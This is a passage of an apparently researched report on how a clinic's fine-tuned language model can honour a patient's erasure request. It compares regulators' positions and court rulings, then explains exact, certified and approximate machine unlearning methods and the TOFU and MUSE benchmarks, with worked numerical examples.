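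The ICO told the developers to identify a lawful basis, be open about what they do, let people exercise their rights and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk, according to Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives modest examples. Anthropic rewrote a privacy policy for people who do not use its products and Apple promised more detail in its documentation, but neither change removes anything from a model.

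In the same announcement, the ICO conceded that current ways of training these models "present technical challenges when it comes to complying with UK data protection law", and it is raising the problem with the government. A developer could cite this concession as evidence that nobody can yet comply fully. But the ICO did not exempt anyone and still expects UK controllers to follow the law. It also warned of growing evidence that people can extract training data from models. It is preparing a statutory code of practice on AI, which may include further guidance.

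The admission concerns the training of large general-purpose models. The clinic would be unwise to rely on it, because the clinic fine-tuned the model itself on its own letters and can do so again. One large developer told the ICO that responsibility for people's rights should fall mainly on whoever deploys a model. The clinic deploys this model and is the only party that has trained on the patient's letters, so it cannot pass the request to anyone else.

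### Two courts on whether weights hold a copy

Two courts dealt with a similar question in copyright law in November 2025. Authors' rights cover copies of their work, so each court had to decide whether a model's weights can be a copy.

In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. AFP's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* (2025) reports that the court ruled OpenAI had infringed copyright both when its models memorised the lyrics and when its chatbot reproduced them. According to Conventus Law, prompts that just asked for a song's text or refrain produced the lyrics, and both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on them. The lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

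The court rejected OpenAI's objection that GEMA had not identified any specific data in the model that constituted the copy. In a passage translated in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), it found that the lyrics were embodied in the model's parameters. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* explains that German law already treats compressed files as copies. The court considered it enough that someone with suitable tools could make the work perceptible again with some probability.

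The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion in Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. According to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, the court ruled that the model was not an "infringing copy", because its weights hold learned patterns and features and do not contain or reproduce Getty's works.

The two rulings' findings of fact are compatible, although The Decoder presents the rulings as a direct contradiction. Tests on books have found models that memorised one novel almost completely and hardly anything of another. What a model keeps from most of its training data can fairly be called "learned patterns", even though "copy" is a fair description of the nine lyrics. The courts conflict only if the London ruling means that weights can never contain a work, however easily the model reproduces it.

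Both are first-instance judgments. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich ruling was not final and covered only those nine lyrics. The Munich court chose not to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice and pointed to a Hungarian case already pending there, C-250/25. OpenAI decided to appeal, and Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, expected the appeal to depend on whether memorisation counts as reproduction.

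Neither ruling binds a data protection authority, but the Munich court's reasoning is close to the EDPB's. Under both, the test is whether someone can extract the content from the model, and no one has to identify the weights that hold it. If a court applied the same reasoning to the patient's letters, the clinic could not defend itself by saying that it doesn't know where in the model they are.

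Data protection also reaches further than copyright in one respect, because copyright protects the wording of a text. A model that summarises a song in its own words may copy nothing, but a model that rewords the patient's diagnosis still discloses what she wanted erased. The EDPB even counts as personal data inaccurate information about a person that a model has inferred statistically. Showing that a model contains no copy of a letter would therefore not establish that it contains no personal data from the letter.

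### The clinic's answer under each position

The table shows how each position applies to the clinic's model, assuming the patient's name and date of birth are enough to make the model output the passage from letter 1.

| Position | Does the duty reach the model? | What follows for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| EDPB | Yes. The model is not anonymous, so Article 17 applies to it | Make the likelihood of obtaining her data insignificant and be able to show it |
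| Hamburg authority | No. The weights store no personal data | Erase the stored copies and deal with any answers that reveal her data |
| CNIL | Yes, since the clinic has found her data in the model | Retrain, unless the cost is disproportionate, which is unlikely here |
| Juliussen and colleagues | Yes | Repeat the fine-tuning without the four letters |
| ICO | Yes, since the model contains personal data | Remove the data, because a filter alone may not be enough |
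| California after AB 1008 | Probably not, because of the exemption for medical information | Follow health privacy law instead |
| Munich court's reasoning, applied to personal data | Yes for letter 1, which the model can reproduce | The clinic need not know which weights hold the passage to be responsible for it |
| London court's reasoning, applied to personal data | No, if weights hold only learned patterns | Much the same as under the Hamburg view |

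In the EU or the UK, the clinic should treat the duty to erase as covering its model. The positions that would exempt the clinic depend on the claim that weights hold only fragments or patterns, and the clinic's own test contradicts that claim for letter 1. The CNIL's argument from cost might protect the developer of the original model, but it hardly helps an organisation that can repeat its own training for a tiny fraction of the price.

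If the test had found no trace of any of the four letters, the clinic could argue that the model contains nothing about this patient. It would have to document how it tested and which attackers it considered, because a regulator would be entitled to ask. If the clinic had published the weights, it would have to consider everyone who could download them, and the passage from letter 2 would matter as much as the one from letter 1.

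The clinic has a month to tell the patient what it has done. Until it has a new model, it can filter out answers about her and restrict who can use the old one. Graßhoff and colleagues, citing the CNIL, treat filters as an emergency measure for cases where every other measure would be disproportionate. Filters are easier to justify for a few weeks while the clinic prepares the new model.

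## Retraining without the record, and designs that make it cheaper

The clinic can remove the four letters' influence from its model by starting again from the published weights and fine-tuning them on the other 49,996 letters. Lawyers dispute whether a patient can demand this, but researchers judge every other method against it. They call the records to be removed the forget set and the remaining records the retain set. In much of their work, they look for ways to reach the same result, or one provably close to it, with less computation.

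### What exact unlearning requires

Fine-tuning twice on the same letters gives two slightly different models, because the program usually shuffles the letters at random. There is therefore no single "model without the four letters" that the clinic could compare its own with. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, compare probabilities instead. Let A be the training procedure, D the full training set, F the forget set and U the unlearning procedure. Then U achieves exact unlearning if, for every (measurable) set T of possible models,

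Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ T] = Pr[A(D \ F) ∈ T].

The left side is the probability of getting a model in T by training on everything and then unlearning F. The right side is the probability of getting a model in T by training without F from the start. For example, T could be the set of all models that give the patient's diagnosis in response to her name. If the two sides are equal for every T, nobody can tell from the finished model whether the clinic trained on her letters.

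Retraining meets this definition because U discards the old model and runs A on D \ F, which makes the two sides identical. The clinic has to start from the published weights, since the old fine-tuned weights would carry the influence of the four letters. If the clinic used the letters to choose a setting, such as when to stop training, that choice is part of A and has to be made again without those four.

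The guarantee comes from the retraining procedure, because no one can prove from the weights alone which records produced them. The clinic's evidence is therefore its documentation of the training run.

Exact unlearning doesn't remove information about the patient in other patients' letters. It also protects her only against someone who sees the new model alone. Shrishak warns that a person who can query a model both before and after unlearning may be able to deduce which data was removed, so the clinic shouldn't keep the old version running beside the new one. The clinic's retraining also doesn't change the base model. If the base model's developer trained it on a newspaper article about the patient, the new model starts with whatever the base model kept from that article.

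### The cost of training again

A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, that is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

Suppose a processor sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and costs $3 an hour to rent. The training then takes 500,000 processor-hours and costs about $1.5 million. Training a model 50 times as large on the same text would cost $75 million. These rough figures leave out staff and failed runs, but costs on this scale are why developers of large models refuse to retrain for each request.

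If the clinic's model has 8 billion weights, one pass over its 50 million tokens takes 1.7 processor-hours and costs about $5, so ten passes would cost about $50. At these prices, the clinic has little reason to look for a cheaper alternative to retraining.

Shrishak notes that retraining is also possible only if the developer still has the training data. To honour future requests by retraining, the clinic must therefore keep the other patients' letters for as long as it uses the model.

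A developer can save some of the work by restarting from a checkpoint that predates the record. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a way to do this that an auditor could check bit by bit. During the original training, the program logs the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. To erase a record, it returns to the last checkpoint before that record first appeared and replays the log, replacing the record with a blank that has zero weight. On a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the replay matched every number in a separate run that left out the same records.

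This is a narrower kind of exactness than the one defined above, because it refers to one particular training run. The developer also has to set up the log and the checkpoints before any request arrives. The method can also save little computation. If the patient's four letters are at random places in the clinic's first pass, the earliest is on average a fifth of the way through that pass. With three passes in total, the clinic would have to replay about 93% of the training.

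### SISA: a separate model for each shard

Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the computation needed for retraining by limiting which parts of a system any one record can influence. Their method, SISA, stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training.

1. The developer divides the training set at random into shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange nothing during training.
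3. Each shard consists of several slices. The program trains on slice 1 and saves a checkpoint, then continues on slices 1 and 2 together and saves another, and so on.
4. To answer a question, the system asks all the models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote.

When someone requests erasure, the developer finds the shard and slice that contain the record, returns to the checkpoint saved just before training on that slice, and retrains from there without the record. The unlearning is exact because neither that checkpoint nor the other shards' models were trained on the record.

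Suppose the clinic had used 20 shards of 2,500 letters each. The chance that a given shard contains none of the patient's four letters is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, so the expected number of shards to retrain is

20 × (1 − 0.95⁴) ≈ 3.7.

The clinic could reduce retraining by putting all of a patient's letters in the same shard, which is easy when it files them by patient. Slices reduce retraining further. Bourtoule and colleagues calculate that, to remove a record from a random slice, the developer has to repeat on average 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the shard's training, where R is the number of slices.

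| How the clinic arranged the letters | Shards to retrain | Share of a full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | About 3.7 | About 19% |
| Grouped by patient | 1 | 5% |
| Grouped by patient, in one of ten slices | Part of 1 | About 3.5% |

The advantage disappears when many people request erasure at once. Simultaneous requests from 60 patients would affect about 95% of the shards, even with each patient's letters grouped. Bourtoule and colleagues also found no speed-up beyond about three requests per shard. A developer who can predict who will ask could put those people's data in a few small shards. In a simulation, this reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%, and the researchers warn that this grouping may make predictions less fair.

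Requests can also depend on the model, as when patients ask for erasure because it has revealed their letters. The clinic would then reuse the models of the unaffected shards, even though those models had influenced who asked. According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), SISA's exact guarantee covers only requests that do not depend on the model. Drawing each shard independently of the others extends a deletion guarantee to requests that do depend on it.

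SISA reduces accuracy because each model learns from less data. With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy on two simple tasks, and unlearning was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on one and 2.45 times as fast on the other. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million images in 1,000 categories, unlearning was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points even when the system had five guesses per image. The loss was much smaller when training started from an already trained model. In a test with ten shards, it was about 4 points with one guess and under 1 point with five. The clinic also starts from a trained model, so its loss might be modest, but classifying images is a much simpler task than writing letters.

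The method is also awkward for large language models. Twenty copies of a 32-gigabyte model take up 640 gigabytes, and storing ten checkpoints for each copy brings the total to 6.4 terabytes. All 20 copies have to run for every word. Because each copy would draft a different letter, the system could not take a majority vote on whole letters and would have to average the copies' probabilities for each next token. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls SISA-style methods rarely practical for modern language models because of the storage and special training pipelines they need. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that they do not work on a model that has already been fully trained. The clinic could still use SISA for its next fine-tuning, but the developer of the base model would have to start training again.

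### Adapters and searchable stores

Much of the storage problem goes away if the shards share one base model. In a technique called LoRA, fine-tuning leaves the published weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a square table of published weights W₀ with d rows and d columns, the adapted table is

W = W₀ + XᵀY,

where X and Y have d columns but only a few rows. If d is 4,096 and each has 8 rows, X and Y together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W₀. Twenty such adapters would take up about 8% of the space of the base model. To erase a patient, the clinic would delete one adapter and train a new one on the remaining letters in that shard.

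*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to avoid even that retraining at first. The researchers train the adapter in the model's last layer on slice 1, then the one in the layer before it on slices 1 and 2, and so on. If a deleted record was in slice 3 of 5, the developer switches off the adapters trained on slice 3 or later and keeps the first two running. The system stays in service but loses what it learned from slices 3 to 5. A deletion from slice 1 would switch off every adapter, so the researchers train several versions with the slices in different orders. A version that starts with slices 4, 5, 1 and 2 loses only its last adapter when someone deletes a record from slice 3.

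They tested this on models with 86 million to 13 billion parameters, which includes the size a clinic might use. They assume, as the clinic does, that requests concern only the fine-tuning data. Another design, Adapter Partition and Aggregation, retrains only the affected adapters without slowing the model's answers. Its developers built it for recommendation systems, and *DP2Unlearning* (2025) criticises it for generalising poorly, scaling badly to large data sets and using a lot of memory.

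The clinic could also keep the letters out of the weights. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its examples and classifies a new case by finding the most similar ones. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) call removal from such a model trivial because it only requires deleting the stored example. A language model can also use stored examples. When a doctor drafts a letter, software searches a store of earlier letters and adds the relevant ones to the prompt, and the published weights don't change.

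Erasure then becomes a storage problem again. The clinic deletes the four letters from the store, along with their search index entries and any logged prompts that include them, and purges the media. It could also encrypt each letter under its own key. The store holds every letter in full, so the clinic has to control who can search it, but it can set permissions for each letter, which nobody can do with weights. The model would learn less of the clinic's style than from training on 50,000 letters, though a few good examples in the prompt may be enough for drafting routine letters.

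### Certified removal

Guo and colleagues accept a small difference from retraining, provided that they can prove a limit on it. Their removal procedure U gives ε-certified removal of a record x if, for every training set D, every x in D and every set T of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[U(A(D), D, x) ∈ T] ÷ Pr[A(D \ x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε.

When ε is 0, the two probabilities are equal and the removal is exact. When ε is 0.1, they differ by a factor of at most 1.11, and when ε is 1, by at most 2.72. A looser version, written (ε, δ), also lets either probability exceed its limit by a small amount δ.

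Bringing the weights close to those of a retrained model is not enough. Guo and colleagues give the example of a weight that is nonzero only if a particular record was in the training set. Even if a procedure shrinks this weight to nearly zero, the remaining value shows that the record was there.

During training, their method adds a random term to the error that the program minimises. When someone asks for a record to be erased, it adjusts the weights by H⁻¹g, the estimate that influence functions use, but with H computed from only the remaining records. For the line fitted to five points, this change makes the estimate exact. With the point (5, 10) left out of H, the formula raises the intercept by 1.8 and lowers the slope by 0.9, which turns y = 0.2 + 1.6x into y = 2.0 + 0.7x, the same line as refitting without that point.

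For other linear models, the adjustment leaves a small error that could reveal something about the deleted record, and the random term hides it. These errors add up with each removal, and the developer has to retrain once they exceed a preset limit. In one experiment on photographs of scenes, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%, but the model could then handle over 10,000 removals before retraining, each requiring less than 1/250 of the computation needed to retrain. The most unusual examples were the hardest to remove.

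The proof covers only models whose error has a single lowest point, such as a fitted line. Language models do not have this property, and for 8 billion weights H would be far too large to compute. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) presents a more recent method, but its example that meets all the assumptions is still regression with linear models. The paper also proves that removing a record barely changes the model if a model trained without that record predicts it well. The point (3, 5) is an extreme case because it lay on the line implied by the other four points.

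### Differential privacy and a patient with four letters

A developer can also limit every record's influence in advance. A training procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set T of models,

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[A(D) ∈ T] ÷ Pr[A(D′) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε.

The usual method limits how far any single record can move the weights at each step and then adds random noise. If someone later asks for erasure, the developer can leave the model as it is and still meet the definition of certified removal. Guo and colleagues reason that if the procedure "never memorizes the training data in the first place", the data does not need to be removed later.

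Bourtoule and colleagues object that each record still has some influence on a differentially private model, and that with ε = 0 the model could learn nothing. Shrishak describes a compromise in which the developer deletes the stored record at once but retrains the model only after enough requests have accumulated. Whether a regulator would accept the delay probably depends on how small ε is.

For the clinic's patient, ε also has to be small enough to cover all four letters. Suppose the clinic had trained with ε = 1 per letter. Removing one letter can change a probability by a factor of e, and removing four, one after another, by

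e × e × e × e = e⁴ ≈ 55.

The guarantee for the patient is therefore ε = 4. Suppose a model trained without her letters has a 1% chance of ranking her true diagnosis first among the alternatives. If one of her letters is in the training set, the guarantee limits that chance to about 2.7%. With four letters, the limit is about 55%, which is hardly any protection. The real risk may be much lower, but the clinic can guarantee only these upper limits.

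The allowance δ grows even faster. Under the rule in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025), (ε, δ) for one record becomes (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) for k records. With four letters, a δ of 0.00001 rises to about 0.0022. To restore ε = 1 for the patient, the clinic could aim for ε = 0.25 per letter, or treat all of one patient's letters as a single record. Either way it would need more noise, which lowers accuracy. In one of Guo and colleagues' experiments, on recognising house numbers with ε at about 0.1, a fully private network was right only 22.7% of the time, while a private network with a linear model that supports record removal on top reached 71.2%.

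### Certificates for neural networks

Koloskova and colleagues avoid multiplying ε by the number of letters because their certificate covers the whole forget set at once. Their method works on neural networks and needs no assumption about the shape of the error. It scales the trained weights down to a fixed maximum size, then fine-tunes on the retain set for a limited number of steps, adding noise at each step. The noise gradually hides the forget set's contribution. Ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set then recovers lost accuracy.

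They tested this with ε = 1 on networks of about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters. On the larger network, the method needed up to 50% fewer passes than retraining to reach a given accuracy, but the biggest saving was at an accuracy of only 30%. They also certified a small network on top of a much larger, frozen, publicly trained one. There the method reached 85% accuracy on a ten-category task about 10% faster than retraining. On a harder task, it reached 60% in 32 passes instead of 34, and a clinic is unlikely to adopt a more complicated procedure for so small a saving.

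Larger networks lose more accuracy because every weight receives noise. When Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied the same method to a small image model in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, its accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 further training steps. The total size of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. At the same noise level per weight, it would be about 43 times larger for a model with 8 billion weights than for one with 4.36 million, the size of another network they used.

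Dolgova and Stich also argue that a certificate of this type cannot offer both good accuracy and a real saving in computation, because it holds for any starting model, including one with random weights. Suppose 100 noisy steps turned the clinic's old model into an accurate, certified one. The certificate implies that the same 100 steps from random weights would produce almost the same range of models, so they would usually produce an accurate one too. Retraining from scratch would then have been just as fast.

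They therefore require the guarantee to hold only for starting models about as far apart as the original and the retrained one, which are usually close together. They also add noise to one block of weights at a time. When they removed one of ten image categories, their method took 0.85 minutes and reached 83.4% accuracy, while retraining took 46 minutes and reached 86.1%. The largest network they used, ResNet-18, has about 11 million parameters, about one seven-hundredth as many as an 8-billion-parameter model.

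The certificate now depends on an estimate of that distance. Dolgova and Stich obtained theirs from ten pairs of training runs, with one run in each pair including the kind of data to be removed and the other excluding it. If the estimate is too low, the true ε is higher than the certified one. For a single request, 20 training runs would take far more compute than retraining once, so the method saves compute only if the developer can reuse the estimate for many requests.

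In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) audited unlearning methods with and without certificates. They repeatedly trained and unlearned models, then tried to tell from the results which batches of data had been in the forget set. From their success rate they calculated the smallest ε each method could have. For certified methods this minimum was very small and contradicted none of the guarantees. For methods without a certificate it often exceeded 50. Even at 50, the limit on the ratio of probabilities is e⁵⁰, which is too high to protect anyone.

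## Changing or filtering a trained model without retraining it

Retraining costs the clinic about $50, but retraining a large general-purpose model can cost millions of dollars. Developers of such models therefore look for cheaper ways to answer an erasure request. They can put a filter between the model and its users, or adjust the trained weights until the model behaves more like one trained without the record. The second approach is called approximate unlearning, and it usually comes with no proof that the result resembles a retrained model.

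### Output filters

An output filter is a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it. If the answer matches a rule, for example a certain name next to a diagnosis, the program blocks it or has the model generate another. An input filter checks the user's prompt in the same way. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that a filter may itself be a machine-learning model, with its own error rate. A developer can also put a standing instruction in front of every prompt, such as an order not to discuss that patient, but the same paper describes such instructions as imprecise.

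Developers like filters because they are quick to set up. The clinic could add the patient's name to a blocklist within minutes of her request, and the model would draft everyone else's letters as before. A filter also works regardless of where the model learned the information. It could block an answer about her illness even if the model learned of it from a letter about her husband.

In the clinic's test, one answer in 1,000 revealed the passage from letter 1. At that rate, a script that collects an answer every second has a 63% chance of seeing the passage within about 17 minutes. If a filter caught 95% of the revealing answers at random, only one answer in 20,000 would reveal the passage, and the script would need about five and a half hours for the same chance. But filters do not miss at random. A filter that searches for the patient's surname may miss every revealing answer when a user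 asks about her by date of birth, and the script would then again need only 17 minutes.

The filter doesn't change the weights, so anyone who copies them gets the model without the filter. Some self-encrypting drives had the same weakness, because anyone who bypassed their password check could read the data. Bogen and colleagues point out that an open-weight model cannot enforce a filter on its own, so each developer who builds on it has to add one.

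A filter can even create a new copy of the data, because it needs some of that information to recognise what to block. The clinic would have to keep a list of people who had asked to be forgotten, perhaps with their diagnoses, and the list would grow with every request. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) consider it impractical to rely on detecting sensitive prompts once many requests have accumulated.

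### Gradient ascent

Training shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the model's error on a record. Gradient ascent does the reverse for the forget set. Let L(F, w) be the average error on the forget set F of a model with weights w. The error on a passage is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Each step replaces w with

w + η∇L(F, w),

where the gradient ∇L lists how fast the error rises with each weight, and η is the step size.

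A tiny model can show what one step does. It completes the sentence "[The patient's name] takes metformin and has …" with either "diabetes" or "something else". It has one weight for her name and one for metformin, both equal to 1. The model adds the weights of the words that appear to get a sum s, and the probability of "diabetes" is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)). For this sentence, s is 2 and the probability is 88%. For a sentence about another patient on metformin, only the metformin weight counts, so s is 1 and the probability is 73%.

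Gradient ascent lowers both weights by η × (1 − probability). With a step size of 5, which is far larger than in practice, that is

5 × (1 − 0.881) ≈ 0.60,

so both weights fall to 0.40. The probability for the patient drops from 88% to 69%, but the probability for the other patient also drops, from 73% to 60%, because both sentences use the weight for metformin.

Suppose the weight for her name came only from her own letter. A model retrained without the letter would have a weight of 0 for her name and 1 for metformin. It would give her a 73% chance of diabetes, like anyone else on the drug. The first step has already taken her probability below that, although neither weight has reached its correct value. Further steps do more damage:

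| Steps | Each weight | "Diabetes" for the patient | "Diabetes" for another patient on metformin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 88% | 73% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 69% | 60% |
| 2 | −1.14 | 9% | 24% |
| 3 | −5.67 | 0.001% | 0.3% |

After three steps the model has practically unlearned what metformin is for. The steps also get bigger, because the factor (1 − probability) approaches 1 as the model forgets. The error has no upper limit, so the procedure has no natural stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the outcome catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. In their experiments on language models, gradient ascent briefly improved forgetting, and then the models began to write gibberish.

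A common remedy is to keep training on the retain set R at the same time. This method, gradient difference, minimises

−L(F, w) + L(R, w).

In the example, the second term would raise the weight for metformin again as soon as the model began making errors about other patients. But nothing would raise the weight for the patient's name, so the model could output text denying that she has diabetes even when the prompt mentions her metformin.

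The damage still spreads in real models. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on facts about invented authors, then used gradient difference to make it forget 5% of those authors. Its answers about the other invented authors got much worse, its answers about real authors got somewhat worse, and its general knowledge stayed nearly the same. In the clinic's model, what it learned from other patients' letters would be most at risk.

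### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake to gradient ascent. Let p be the probability that the current model gives to a passage in the forget set, and p₀ the probability that the original model gave it. Zhang and colleagues minimise the average over the forget set of

(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where β is a positive constant. The resulting step is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by

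2p^β ÷ (p^β + p₀^β).

This factor is 1 at the start, when p equals p₀, and shrinks towards 0 as p falls. In the example, once the patient's probability has fallen from 88% to 9%, the factor with β = 1 is about 0.19. The next step lowers each weight by 0.87, whereas gradient ascent would lower it by 4.5. With a smaller β, the factor shrinks more slowly, and as β approaches 0 the method turns into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

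The brake limits how far the weights move, but not which ones. The weight for metformin still falls along with the weight for the name, so developers usually add a retain term to NPO as well. Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find in their experiments that this term also improved forgetting. They suspect that it preserves the form of a normal answer while NPO changes the facts in it.

A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to prefer a substitute answer, such as "I don't know", over the real one. Models trained this way also tend to say they don't know the answers to common-sense questions.

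### Scrambling the model's internal signals

A language model consists of many layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) interferes with these numbers. As Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the method minimises the sum of two squared distances:

‖h(forget text) − r‖² + ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖².

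Here h stands for the activations at a chosen layer, h₀ for the original model's activations at that layer, and r for a target in a random direction. The first term turns the activations on the forget text into noise by pushing them toward r, and the second keeps the activations on other text close to h₀.

The later layers then receive little usable information when a prompt concerns the patient. But the objective depends only on weights up to the chosen layer, so RMU leaves the later weights unchanged and does not remove any part of a letter they hold.

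### Subtracting weights

Another approach edits the weights by arithmetic. The developer trains the model even more on the forget set, records how far each weight moves, and then moves the original weights by the same amount in the opposite direction:

w_new = w − (w_more − w) = 2w − w_more.

The difference in brackets is called a task vector. In the metformin example, one more training step on the patient's sentence would raise both weights from 1 to 1.60. Subtracting that increase of 0.60 from the original weights leaves each at 0.40, the same result as one step of gradient ascent. With longer training, the two methods give different results because ordinary training slows down once the model fits the sentence.

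That may explain a poor result in *MUSE*, a benchmark by Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), where the method lowered a model's score for reproducing the Harry Potter books only from 99.8 to 99.7 out of 100. The model already reproduced the text so well that extra training probably had little left to change. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) is an example of continuing research on the idea.

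Eldan and Russinovich's method, Who's Harry Potter, subtracts next-token probabilities. It needs a second model trained further on the data to be forgotten and leaves the first model unchanged, so the operator ends up storing more of that data than before.

### Distilling the model into fresh weights

All these methods start from weights that held the data. Some of it may remain there unused, and further training could bring it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues try to prevent this by transferring only the model's behaviour through distillation, in which a student model learns to give the same next-token probabilities as a teacher. Their teacher is a model that has already been through one of the methods that need less computation. A student that starts from random weights can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal.

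Training a student from nothing is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the teacher's weights and repairing them. The student starts from

(1 − α) × teacher's weights + α × β × random noise.

The student is a copy of the teacher when α = 0 and a new random model when α = β = 1. A higher α removes more of what was left in the weights, but the model then takes longer to repair.

They tested this on models with about 100 million parameters. They tried to remove Korean from a model trained on English and Korean, and to remove multiplication and division from another while keeping addition and subtraction. At its strongest setting, the method was as hard to reverse as retraining on filtered data and took 60 to 80% as much computation. On a model with 2 billion parameters, it lowered the score on a general-knowledge test by 4.88% on average and no longer had a clear advantage over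 other methods. The researchers attribute this to a short repair phase, which used 0.015% as much data as the original training.

Forgetting Korean, which made up half of the training text, is a very different task from forgetting four letters out of 50,000. The student can learn anything that the teacher's outputs still reveal. Saving 20 to 40% on a $50 job also matters little to the clinic.

### How TOFU and MUSE score forgetting

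To score these methods, researchers need a test case where they know what a retrained model would do. Maini and colleagues built TOFU for this purpose by having GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned one model on all 200 authors and a reference model on only the authors to be kept. An unlearning method then has to make the first model forget the other 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10%).

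For each question about a forgotten author, the tester calculates the truth ratio:

average probability of five wrong answers ÷ probability of a reworded correct answer.

Each probability is adjusted for the length of the answer. A ratio of 0.25 means that the model still gives the true answer a clearly higher probability than false ones, and a ratio near 1 means that it gives them about the same probability. The rewording reveals models that have lost the exact sentence but kept the fact.

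The tester then uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distributions of these ratios in the unlearned model and the reference model. The test's p-value is called the "forget quality", and a value above 0.05 counts as a pass. A pass means only that the test found no difference, and differences are harder to detect in small samples. With two authors, or 40 questions, the two cumulative distributions must differ by about 30 percentage points at some value for the model to fail. With 20 authors, or 400 questions, about 10 points are enough. A test based on one patient's four letters could therefore miss a large difference.

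TOFU also measures model utility, which combines nine scores on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. It uses the harmonic mean so that one low score sharply reduces the result. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.48.

MUSE uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It tests whether the model can still reproduce the forget set word for word or answer questions about it, and whether a membership test can detect that the model was trained on it. It also measures the model's remaining abilities and how well the method handles larger forget sets and requests that arrive in sequence.

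The membership score is

(AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) ÷ AUC of retrained model,

where AUC measures how well the test separates the forget set from text that the model never saw. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing. In MUSE, values near 0 mean that the model finds the forget set suspiciously familiar, and values near 1 mean that it finds it suspiciously strange. If the retrained model has an AUC of 0.5 and the unlearned one 0.9, the score is +80%, a sign of too much unlearning. Lee, Huang and colleagues give the example of a patient whose record a diagnostic model has unlearned. If an outsider can tell that the record was in the training data, they can link the patient to the disease.

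A forget-set score of zero is therefore not the goal. On the news articles, the retrained model scored 20.8 out of 100 for reproducing the forget set and 33.1 for answering questions about it, because some of the words can be guessed. Without a retain term, gradient ascent and NPO scored zero on both measures, but they also scored zero on the articles the model was supposed to retain.

### The best results so far

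The early scores are now mainly of historical interest. None of the four methods in the original TOFU paper passed the test, even when the model had to forget only two authors. Within months, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on that task, where the maximum is 1.

In 2025 Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on the hardest standard TOFU task, with 27 rounds of tuning for each. Their overall score combined forgetting, privacy and utility. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, scored highest at 0.53, followed by RMU at 0.52, and five of the eight scored 0.15 or less. The retrained model scored 0.58. Dorna and colleagues caution that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings.

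They also tested the measures themselves on 60 models, half of which had trained on the facts in question. Given one model that had trained on the facts and one that hadn't, word overlap with the correct answer, a very common measure, ranked the first higher only 79% of the time. The truth ratio did so 95% of the time.

New methods keep appearing, and each tends to perform best in its own paper's comparison. *EvoMU* (2026) reports the highest utility on the 20-author task, where some rivals forgot too much and others too little. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports the best balance of forgetting and utility among the methods it tested. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* lists a method, UNLEARN, that passes at all three sizes with almost no loss of utility. However, the survey describes forget quality as a comparison with the original model, not the retrained one,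 so its figures may not be comparable with the others.

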